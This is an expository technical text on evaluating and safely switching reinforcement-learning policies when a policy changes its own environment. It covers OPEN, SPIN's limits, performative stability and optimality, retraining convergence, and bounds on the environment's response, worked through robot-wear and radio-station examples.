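Under active nonstationarity, today's choice of policy affects how well every policy will perform later. For example, a robot's motors wear out faster under a policy that works them harder. Under passive nonstationarity, the environment changes in the same way whichever policy is in use, as when a patient starts taking steroids and needs more insulin. A forecast that treats active nonstationarity as passive can be badly wrong.

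Chandak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that does one task a day. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but each run wears the motors and lowers all later returns by a small fraction. If that fraction is 5%, running earns less than 8 after five runs:

| Runs so far | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from running today | 10 | 9.5 | 8.57 | 7.74 | 5.99 | 2.15 |
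| Return from walking today | 8 | 7.6 | 6.86 | 6.19 | 4.79 | 1.72 |

A robot that always walks keeps earning 8. But running earns 25% more than walking in every column, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes selects the policy of running every day.

SPIN's guarantee does not prevent this, because it compares two policies in the same environment on the same future day. After 30 runs, running earns 2.15 and the baseline policy of walking would earn 1.72. Every decision to run has satisfied the guarantee, although the robot could still be earning 8. Chandak's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, therefore limits SPIN to changes that past actions do not influence.

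### Wear from another policy

Suppose the behavior policy makes the robot run on 20% of days, and a candidate policy would make it run on 80%. On an unworn robot, the candidate's performance is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. While the behavior policy is in use, the motors lose an average of 1% a day, so the candidate's estimated performance also falls by 1% a day. If the candidate replaces the behavior policy, the decline speeds up to 4% a day.

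A forecast that continues the recorded trend from 9.6 gives 7.1 after 30 days, but the true value is 2.8. Better estimates of past performance would not help, because the data would still come from a robot that mostly walked. The forecast can also be too low. If the records come from a policy that mostly runs, a careful candidate appears to decline rapidly, even though it would cause little wear itself.

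### A fixed rule of change

OPEN, short for off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains, is the method that Chandak and colleagues propose for this problem. It forecasts a candidate's total return over the next L episodes, on the assumption that

Pr( ρ(π, i + 1) = y | Mᵢ; π′ ) = Pr( ρ(π, i + 1) = y | ρ(π, i); π′ )

Here π is the policy under evaluation, π′ is whichever policy runs in episode i, and Mᵢ is the environment in that episode. Once we know π's current performance and which policy is running, no further detail of the environment helps to predict π's next performance. The rule that determines π's next performance from these two facts must also stay the same over time. For the robot, a run lowers performance by 5% on both day 3 and day 300.

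SPIN models performance as a function of the episode number, while OPEN models it as a function of the previous performance. OPEN can therefore allow for jumps, as long as they follow a pattern visible in past data. Passive change is the special case in which π′ has no effect on the change.

One past performance value is often not enough to predict the next. If performance follows a seasonal wave, it passes through the same value on the way up and on the way down. Two past values show the direction, and for a pure wave they determine the next value exactly. OPEN can therefore condition on several past performances.

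Chandak and colleagues note that the assumption fails if a motor degrades without affecting performance until it breaks. It can also fail when wear and outside change combine. A worn robot on easy ground may perform exactly as well as a new one on rough ground, but their future performance will differ.

Modeling the wear directly would also require assumptions about how wear develops and how it affects performance, and Chandak points out that the records may not reveal the wear at all. If a sensor can measure it, though, that measurement is probably a better guide to future performance than the robot's past returns.

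### Weighting the records twice

To determine how the candidate policy would change the environment, OPEN estimates how the candidate would have performed on day i + 1 if it had also been running on day i. Ordinary importance sampling corrects only for the actions on day i + 1, so OPEN multiplies the ordinary estimate by Cᵢ, the importance weight of the complete episode on day i.

In the robot example, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a run and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a walk. These are the possible records for two neighboring days, starting with an unworn robot:

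| Recorded actions | Share of records | Return on the second day | Ordinary estimate | Estimate × first day's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, run | 4% | 9.5 | 38 | 152 |
| Run, walk | 16% | 7.6 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Walk, run | 16% | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Walk, walk | 64% | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 8.32 | 9.50 | 9.22 |

The ordinary estimates average 1% below 9.6, which is the decline under the behavior policy. With the extra weight, the average is 4% below, which is the decline the candidate would cause.

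This works because a policy can affect tomorrow's environment only through what happens today, so reweighting today's episodes to match the candidate policy also gives the mix of environments that the candidate would have produced. The weight has to cover the whole episode because every action in it may add wear. If actions from several earlier days affected tomorrow directly, rather than only through the condition of the motors, each of those days would need a weight too.

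If all change is passive, the extra weight only adds noise. If the candidate policy collected the data, every weight is 1, and the data already include the decline it causes.

### Why noise flattens the trend

The next step is to regress next performance on current performance. In the simplest case, next performance = θ × current performance, with θ = 0.96 for the robot's candidate. But current performance is itself an estimate, and noise in a regression's input harms the fit more than noise in its output.

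Take a series whose true values vary around zero with variance 1, where each value is on average 0.9 times the one before. Add independent noise with variance 9. Least squares through the origin divides the average product of neighboring estimates by the average square of an estimate. The first is 0.9, because independent noise cancels out. The second is 1 + 9 = 10, because squaring an estimate squares its noise as well. The slope comes out as 0.09, a tenth of the true one, however long the record. In general,

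estimated slope → θ × signal / (signal + noise)

An extreme estimate is mostly due to luck, which does not carry over to the next day. A forecast with a slope of 0.09 returns to the average almost immediately, so the trend disappears.

Chandak and colleagues also apply this formula to records from another policy, where it does not hold. The formula requires the errors in the input and the output to be uncorrelated, but Cᵢ appears in both. For the robot, it predicts a slope of about 0.27, whereas least squares gives 0.915. A slope of 0.915 is still seriously wrong, because it leaves 7% of the robot's performance after 30 days, when the true figure is 29%.

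### The previous estimate as an instrument

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a quantity correlated with a regression's input but not with the noise in that input. OPEN's basic version uses the estimate from one episode earlier as its instrument.

In the series above, estimates two steps apart have an average product of 0.81, and estimates one step apart have 0.9. Dividing the first by the second gives the correct slope, 0.9. The noise cancels out because no estimate is multiplied by itself. With the importance weight added, the formula is

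θ̂ = Σ ρ̂(π, i − 1) Cᵢ ρ̂(π, i + 1) / Σ ρ̂(π, i − 1) ρ̂(π, i)

Chandak and colleagues prove that yesterday's estimate can serve as an instrument under active change, even though yesterday's actions helped to create today's environment. Today's estimate is unbiased in whatever environment results, so its error averages zero. The instrument also solves the problem of the shared weight Cᵢ, because it comes from a different episode.

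If an instrument is only weakly correlated with the input, the denominator is close to zero and the slope can take almost any value. In practice, Chandak and colleagues found the previous estimate too noisy to work well, so they replaced it with both the recorded return and a scaled-down version of the importance-weighted return.

Multiplying two weights can also produce extreme values, such as the 152 in the table. OPEN's final version handles this in the same way as Prognosticator's weighted regression. It fits the recorded returns themselves and multiplies each squared error by CᵢCᵢ₊₁. In the robot example, the regression's targets are now between 7.6 and 10, with weights of 16, 1, 1 and 1/16, and their weighted average is still 9.22.

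The complete method has four steps:

1. Compute the importance weight of every past episode, and the candidate's estimated return in it.
2. Learn to predict each episode's return from earlier episodes, which gives a smoother series of past performances.
3. Fit the rule that leads from these smoothed values to the next return, weighting each pair of episodes by CᵢCᵢ₊₁.
4. Apply the rule again and again, feeding each forecast back in as an input, and add up the next L forecasts.

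Long episodes remain a problem. In the earlier ten-step example, the average squared weight was 141. For a pair of episodes it is 141², so roughly 20,000 recorded pairs provide as much information as one pair collected under the candidate policy.

### What the theorems prove

Chandak and colleagues prove that both versions are consistent, meaning the estimated slope converges to the true one as the record grows. The proofs require the fixed rule of change, bounded importance ratios, correlation between neighboring estimates, and linear functions in both regressions. They cover only rules with a single past value. The experiments used 400, so the proofs do not cover the version tested.

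The proofs also need the average product of neighboring performances to stay away from zero. A robot that only wears out does not meet this condition because its returns shrink toward zero, so late records add almost no information about the slope. With a decline of 1% a day, even an endless record is only about as informative as 100 days with an unworn robot. By a rough calculation, the slope's standard error never falls below about 0.5 in the plain version, or 0.08 in the weighted one.

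A small error in the slope causes a larger percentage error in longer forecasts. If the slope is estimated as 0.95 instead of 0.96, the forecast for day 30 is 27% too low.

### Four simulated tests

OPEN's experiments covered all three kinds of change:

| Simulator | What changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robot | Running lowers later returns | Active |
| Mountain Car | The engine weakens in proportion to the car's average speed | Active |
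| Diabetes treatment | The patient's body parameters oscillate | Passive |
| Medical evacuation | Urgent calls come and go in waves, and heavily used air ambulances get slower | Hybrid |

In the evacuation problem, a dispatcher sends four air ambulances to emergencies in 34 zones of a conflict region. Each emergency has one of three priority levels, and an ambulance on a minor call cannot respond to an urgent one.

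In each test, a behavior policy ran for 2,000 episodes, and the task was to predict the return a candidate policy would get over the next 200. The robot mostly walked under the behavior policy and mostly ran under the candidate. In the other three simulators, the candidate was nearly optimal for the unchanging version of the problem, and the behavior policy was an equal mix of the candidate and random actions. To estimate the true return, Chandak and colleagues copied the environment after the 2,000 episodes and averaged the candidate's returns over 30 simulated futures.

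The experiments compared OPEN with weighted importance sampling over all past data, a sliding-window version that used only the last 400 episodes, and weighted Prognosticator. Weighted importance sampling did well when nothing changed, but its bias grew with the speed of change. Prognosticator followed the changes better, and OPEN predicted better than Prognosticator, even for the diabetes patient, whose changes were purely passive. In one run with the robot, performance fell slowly for 2,000 episodes, and OPEN correctly forecast that it would fall faster once the candidate policy was deployed. A sliding window cannot forecast this because all its data come from before the faster fall.

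OPEN did worse when the environment changed quickly, and its forecasts sometimes varied so much that their mean squared error was high. Low bias can hide this error. For example, if the true value is 10, forecasts of 0 and 20 are unbiased on average, but both are useless to someone with a single patient or robot, who gets only one forecast.

The test conditions were also fairly favorable to importance sampling. The behavior policy was an equal mix of the candidate policy and random actions, which keeps each individual ratio below 2, whereas a real behavior policy may rarely take the actions that the candidate prefers.

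### What a safety test would need

OPEN gives a single number with no confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". They describe a hard choice between OPEN, which allows for a changing environment, and methods that have confidence intervals but assume the environment is stationary.

The missing interval matters a great deal for the robot. A standard error of 0.08 around a slope of 0.96 gives a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 1.12. The robot's performance could be falling by a fifth every day at the lower end or improving by 12% a day at the upper end.

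SPIN's wild bootstrap cannot simply take over, because its theorem assumes independent episodes and a regression whose inputs are known exactly. One alternative is to test possible slopes one at a time. If θ₀ is the true slope, the products

ρ̂(π, i − 1) × [Cᵢ ρ̂(π, i + 1) − θ₀ ρ̂(π, i)]

average zero. The confidence interval would consist of every θ₀ for which their observed average is close enough to zero to be due to chance. With a weak instrument, almost every slope would survive, and the interval would rightly be enormous. The bound on the slope would then have to become a bound on the total return, and nobody appears to have worked this out for OPEN.

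SPIN tests which policy will do better in a given environment. Under active change, the test would also have to compare the future that the candidate creates with the future that the baseline creates, so each policy would need its own forecast with its own weights.

The length of those futures can decide the result. Over eight days, a robot that always runs earns 67.3 in total, while one that always walks earns 64. A test with perfect forecasts and reviews every eight days would therefore approve running at every review, until the motors were ruined. From the eleventh day on, walking has the higher total. A short-horizon test would have to put a price on the wear that remains at the end. (If the robot's retirement date is known, the best plan is to walk until the last five days and then run.)

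Mistakes are also harder to undo when the policy changes the environment. In a passive environment, a clinic that returns to the baseline policy gets the performance it would have had anyway. Running wears down a robot, so if it runs for eight days by mistake and then goes back to walking, it earns 5.3 a day instead of 8. A trial period would remove the noise from importance sampling, but it would also cause the wear that the test is supposed to prevent.

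A known limit on wear may be more useful than an estimated slope. If the manufacturer can guarantee that a day of running never reduces performance by more than 0.1%, running will average at least 9.5 a day over the first 100 days, well above 8. If the limit is 1%, the guaranteed average is only 6.3, and the robot should keep walking. This bound is similar to the speed limits on drift for sliding windows, and computing it requires the current performance of both policies but no forecast of the trend. The bound fails if the manufacturer is wrong, for example if a motor breaks without warning.

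### Later work on bounds and control

Several recent papers provide guarantees for policies that influence their own data, but that is a narrower problem than wear, where a policy's actions change the environment itself. *Conformal Policy Control* limits how much more likely any action can be under a new policy than under a trusted safe policy. It uses data from the safe policy to choose the loosest limit that keeps the expected loss acceptable, and its guarantee holds for finite samples. The guarantee assumes, in a footnote, that the environment is stationary, so past and future differ only in how the policy chooses actions.

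*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on expected loss with a stronger guarantee. For large samples, the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds the permitted level is at most δ. The method uses a bootstrap to compute upper bounds on the risk of all candidate policies at once, and assumes that a safe policy is available if none passes. It accounts for the dependence of each policy on data collected under earlier ones, but requires the situations in which the policy acts to be independent draws from one distribution. A robot does not meet this requirement if its situation includes the condition of its motors, which depends on its earlier actions.

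*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a safety threshold over from one episode's controller to the next, adding an allowance for how much the change of controller could shift the results. Those results depend only on the controller and a starting state drawn from a fixed distribution, so the paper's setting doesn't include wear between episodes. A similar allowance for wear would suit the robot. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for repeated retraining toward a stable point when decisions alter the data.

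OPEN evaluates a given policy. Chandak and colleagues leave the search for a better one to future work, but research on bandits has studied that search in simpler settings. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) distinguishes restless options, whose rewards change with time, from rested ones, whose rewards change only when the agent chooses them. Its framework uses a graph to specify which options' rewards change when the agent picks a particular one. A model of the robot needs such links, because running also lowers the return from walking.

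*Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) studies options that improve with use, such as training algorithms that make progress only while they run. It proves lower bounds on regret and describes the problem as harder than when rewards change with time. An option that looks poor now may become the best, but the agent can find out only by using it. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) makes the problem easier by assuming that each option's reward is a linear function of how often the agent has used it.

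That paper also separates dynamic regret from policy regret. Dynamic regret, the shortfall from the best choice each day, is zero for a robot that always runs, because running earns more than walking on any given day. Policy regret compares the robot's total with what it would have earned if it had followed another policy from the start. After 30 days, the robot has earned 157 by always running and would have earned 240 by always walking, so its policy regret is at least 83.

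## Retraining until policy and environment settle

OPEN forecasts how a policy will change its environment. Other researchers model the environment as a function of the policy in use, M(π), and look for a policy that they would have no reason to change once the environment has responded to it.

The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to policies, which may change both the rewards and the transition probabilities.

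### Stable and optimal policies

Let ρ(π; M(π′)) be the performance of policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy does better in the environment that π produces:

ρ(π; M(π)) ≥ ρ(π′; M(π)) for every π′

It is performatively optimal if no other policy does better in the environment which that other policy would produce:

ρ(π; M(π)) ≥ ρ(π′; M(π′)) for every π′

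Mandal and colleagues show the difference with an example that has one state and two actions. It is like a radio station that plays new songs for a share θ of its time and hits for the rest. As θ rises, listeners enjoy new songs less and hits more, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a new song and 0.5 + 0.2θ for a hit.

| Share of new songs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new song earns | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
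| A hit earns | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.300 |

The optimal share is 0.25, but it isn't stable. Hits earn more than new songs at that share, so a station that follows its latest data drops the new songs, and its average falls from 0.525 to 0.5. Playing only hits is stable because both kinds of song then earn 0.5, and the station sees no reason in its new data to bring new songs back.

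In prediction, the optimal model's forecasts can be further from the true probabilities than the stable model's. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a higher forecast makes an event more likely. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 75% for an event that then happens 75% of the time, while the optimal model predicts 83% for an event that happens 77% of the time. The optimal model still has the lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

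Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond weakly to the deployed model and the loss function curves strongly around its minimum. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal without such conditions.

### When retraining converges

Repeated retraining is the usual way to look for a stable point. The user deploys a model, collects data from the environment it produces, finds the best model for those data, deploys that one, then repeats the process. In the prediction example, each round replaces the model's parameter θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25.

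Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < c/s

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The loss has a curvature of at least c, and its slope can change at a rate of at most s. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εs/c. If the loss is a straight line, c is zero, and even a tiny response of the data to the model can move the best model from one end of its range to the other in every round.

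They tried this on 18,357 loan records with simulated applicants, who adjusted three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted little and diverged when they adjusted a lot. A version that took one small step per round also converged when applicants adjusted little, although none of the tested settings met the condition in its theorem. The conditions therefore guarantee convergence but are stricter than this simulation needed.

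Retraining tends to make a policy jump between extremes because total reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Suppose a navigation service sends a share θ of drivers to the highway and the rest to a back road. A trip earns 1.2 − θ on the highway and θ on the back road, so each road gets worse as more drivers use it. At θ = 0.9 the back road looks better, and retraining sends everyone there. The empty highway then looks better, so the next retraining sends everyone to the highway, and the policy keeps switching forever. The stable share is 0.6, where both roads earn the same.

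Mandal and colleagues stop the jumping with regularization. They subtract λ/2 times the sum of squared visit frequencies from the objective, which favors policies that spread their visits. With λ = 2, the share in the road example moves from 0.9 through 0.35, 0.63, 0.49 and 0.56 before settling at 0.53. With λ = 0.5, it still jumps between 0 and 1. Stronger regularization moves the stable point further from the original one, toward an even split.

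For a problem with S states, their theorem guarantees convergence if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of rewards and transition probabilities. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, λ has to be about 2 million. The visit frequencies add up to 10 in this case. With four actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards could shift them by no more than about three millionths in any given environment. The theorem would thus guarantee convergence to a policy that practically ignores its rewards.

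Much weaker regularization was enough in the experiments. A learner steered an actor through a grid where some cells carried a penalty of 0.5, and other agents could override its moves. A parameter controlled how sharply these agents responded to each new policy. With regularization strength λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when this parameter was 200. When the parameter was 10, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased. When the learner had only sampled runs, it got close to the stable policy but didn't reach it exactly, and larger samples brought it closer.

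*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence results to a standard model for problems with very many states. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) covers several learners that share an environment. Its result guarantees that some round comes close to equilibrium, but not that the last one does.

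### Environments that respond slowly

Listeners' tastes change gradually. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model this kind of change in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, where each new environment depends on the previous one as well as on the policy. They assume that if one policy stays in use, the environment approaches a limit that does not depend on where it started. The robot with worn motors violates this assumption because walking never repairs the motors.

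They compare three retraining schedules. Ordinary retraining updates the policy every round. Delayed retraining keeps each policy for k rounds so that the environment can adjust, then learns only from the last round's data. Mixed delayed retraining also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, with more from recent rounds. In their experiments, the three rounds before an update supplied about 30%, 33% and 37% of the data, from oldest to newest.

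In a similar grid world, the overriding agent moved only part of the way toward its new response in each round. Over 20 trials, the mixed schedule settled fastest, both when the agent moved 50% of the way per round and when it moved 15%, even though this schedule updated the policy only every third round. Rank and colleagues measured settling by how far each policy was from the average of the last ten policies in the same run, so the comparison doesn't show which schedule earns the most reward along the way.

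### Mixtures of policies

If the environment responds abruptly, there may be no stable policy. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Choosing at random between 0.499 and 0.5 nearly solves this, because the outcome is then 1 half the time and no fixed prediction would have a noticeably lower squared error on the resulting data.

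Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that learning algorithms whose average regret shrinks to zero can find such mixtures for any response, however abrupt. Each mixture combines the models that the algorithm produces along the way. The loss still has to be convex. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a bounded nonconvex loss for which every mixture is at least 1/4 away from stability.

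The results for policies are less encouraging. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two goals. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no fixed policy would have received more reward in the environments that the mixture produced. It is locally stable if, to a first approximation, no small change of policy would increase reward.

In a simple version of Mandal's example, an agent must pass two doors by going left or right, and the same side is safe at both. The environment picks the safe side that makes the current policy survive least often. An agent that goes left or right at random survives 25% of the time. If each side is safe half the time, always going left would survive 50% of the time, so the random policy is not globally stable. But going left slightly more often gains almost nothing, because the agent survives more often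 when left is safe but less often when right is safe, and the two changes nearly cancel.

Mandal proves that a simple algorithm approaches local stability however the environment responds to the policy. For global stability, he assumes that transition probabilities stay within ε_P of some fixed reference, and a gap of up to γε_P/(1 − γ)³ may remain. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, while returns range from 0 to 10. He also proves that an algorithm with limited data cannot avoid some gap, but his lower bound for the same values is only about 0.01.

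### Aiming for the optimum

An algorithm can also look for the optimal policy directly. In the radio example, an ordinary policy gradient holds the environment fixed, so its derivative of the average with respect to the share of new songs, θ, is −0.4θ, which always favors hits. Including the listeners' response adds 0.2(1 − 2θ). The full gradient is then 0.2(1 − 4θ), which is zero at the optimal share of 0.25.

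*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a general policy gradient theorem that includes the environment's response to the policy, and an algorithm based on the theorem. Using such a gradient requires knowing or estimating that response.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full gradient by trial. They alter the policy slightly in opposite directions, let the environment respond to each version, and compare the results. A radio station could try shares of 0.2 and 0.3, find that both earn 0.524, and conclude that the best share is about halfway between. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets as close as desired, in polynomial time, to the policy that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that every state is visited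 regularly, and that regularization is strong compared with the environment's response.

In their simulation, this method did better than repeated retraining, whether or not the score included the bonus. But under their theorem, halving the permitted distance from the optimum takes roughly 16 times as many policy evaluations, and a clinic could try only a few policies. Some of the altered versions may also be worse than the baseline policy, and the guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end.

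### What this means for a safe switch

None of these convergence results implies that each new policy improves on the previous one. If the radio station starts at the optimal share, retraining lowers its average at the first step and then converges.

As with the robot that runs every day, a safety test like SPIN's would not prevent this. At a share of 0.25, where the data were collected, playing only hits would earn 0.55, against 0.525 for the baseline. With enough data the switch passes the test, and the station ends up earning 0.5.

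If listeners respond slowly, a trial run may not reveal the mistake either. Suppose they move 15% of the way to their new tastes each day. The all-hits policy then beats the old average for the first four days, and its eight-day average is still slightly higher, at 0.526, so only a longer trial would show the loss.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, measured how often such reversals happen in simulated games. In 51 of 90 decisions, none of the policy updates that ranked best in a quick evaluation were among the best after the environment had responded. In a separate test on a small poker game, 2.5% of the updates that looked like improvements made things worse when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% did when opponents adapted for eight.

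Their own method runs a limited number of resource-intensive evaluations, which include the response, on the candidates where the result is most likely to change the decision. In simulated highway driving, the average loss from picking the wrong update was 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the evaluations were spread evenly. The method picks the update with the highest expected gain, but does not limit the probability of choosing one that is worse than the current policy.

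Wang and colleagues also prove a simple condition for a safe choice. If the estimated performance of every policy is within e of its true value after the response, an estimated gain above 2e is a real gain. When the baseline has been running long enough for the environment to settle, only the candidate needs an allowance for the response. A safety test could then require

candidate's lower bound − B > baseline's upper bound

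where B is the most that the environment's response can take away from the candidate.

If the station knows that rewards move by at most 0.2 times the change in share, then B is 0.05 for a switch from 0.25 to 0. The estimated lead is only 0.025, so the test correctly rejects the switch. For a station that plays only new songs, switching to hits has an estimated lead of 0.4 and a B of 0.2, so the switch passes the test, and the average rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But the test also rejects some real improvements. A move from 0.4 to 0.25 would raise the average from 0.516 to 0.525, but it fails because its estimated lead of 0.024 is less than its B of 0.03.

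Two recent methods use allowances of this kind. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write inventory policies, tests candidates by replaying past data and subtracts a budget for the largest possible mismatch between replay and deployment. If the budget is large enough and the statistical bounds hold, every candidate that passes is at least as good as the baseline after deployment. This guarantee applies to each step, but the user has to supply the budget.

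*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) guarantees safety constraints instead of higher returns. Imagine a car that keeps a margin around the predicted paths of pedestrians, who react to how it drives. After each deployment, the method measures the margin q that would have been wide enough with the chosen probability. It then sets the next margin r to

r = q + κ|r − r_old|

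where κ is an assumed limit on how strongly the change in margin can affect the pedestrians. If the old margin was 2 meters, the measured one is 1 meter and κ is 0.5, the next margin is 1.33 meters. If the measurement stays at 1 meter, the one after that is 1.11.

As of December 2026, no published method appears to guarantee that every switch will yield a higher return than the baseline without assuming a limit on how much the environment changes in response. Records collected under the baseline cannot supply that limit, because they don't include the environment that the candidate would produce. Small trial changes can show how the environment responds to similar policies, but it may respond differently to a larger switch. In problems with many steps, allowing even a modest change in transition probabilities can make B too large for any candidate to pass, as it did for drift from outside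 causes.
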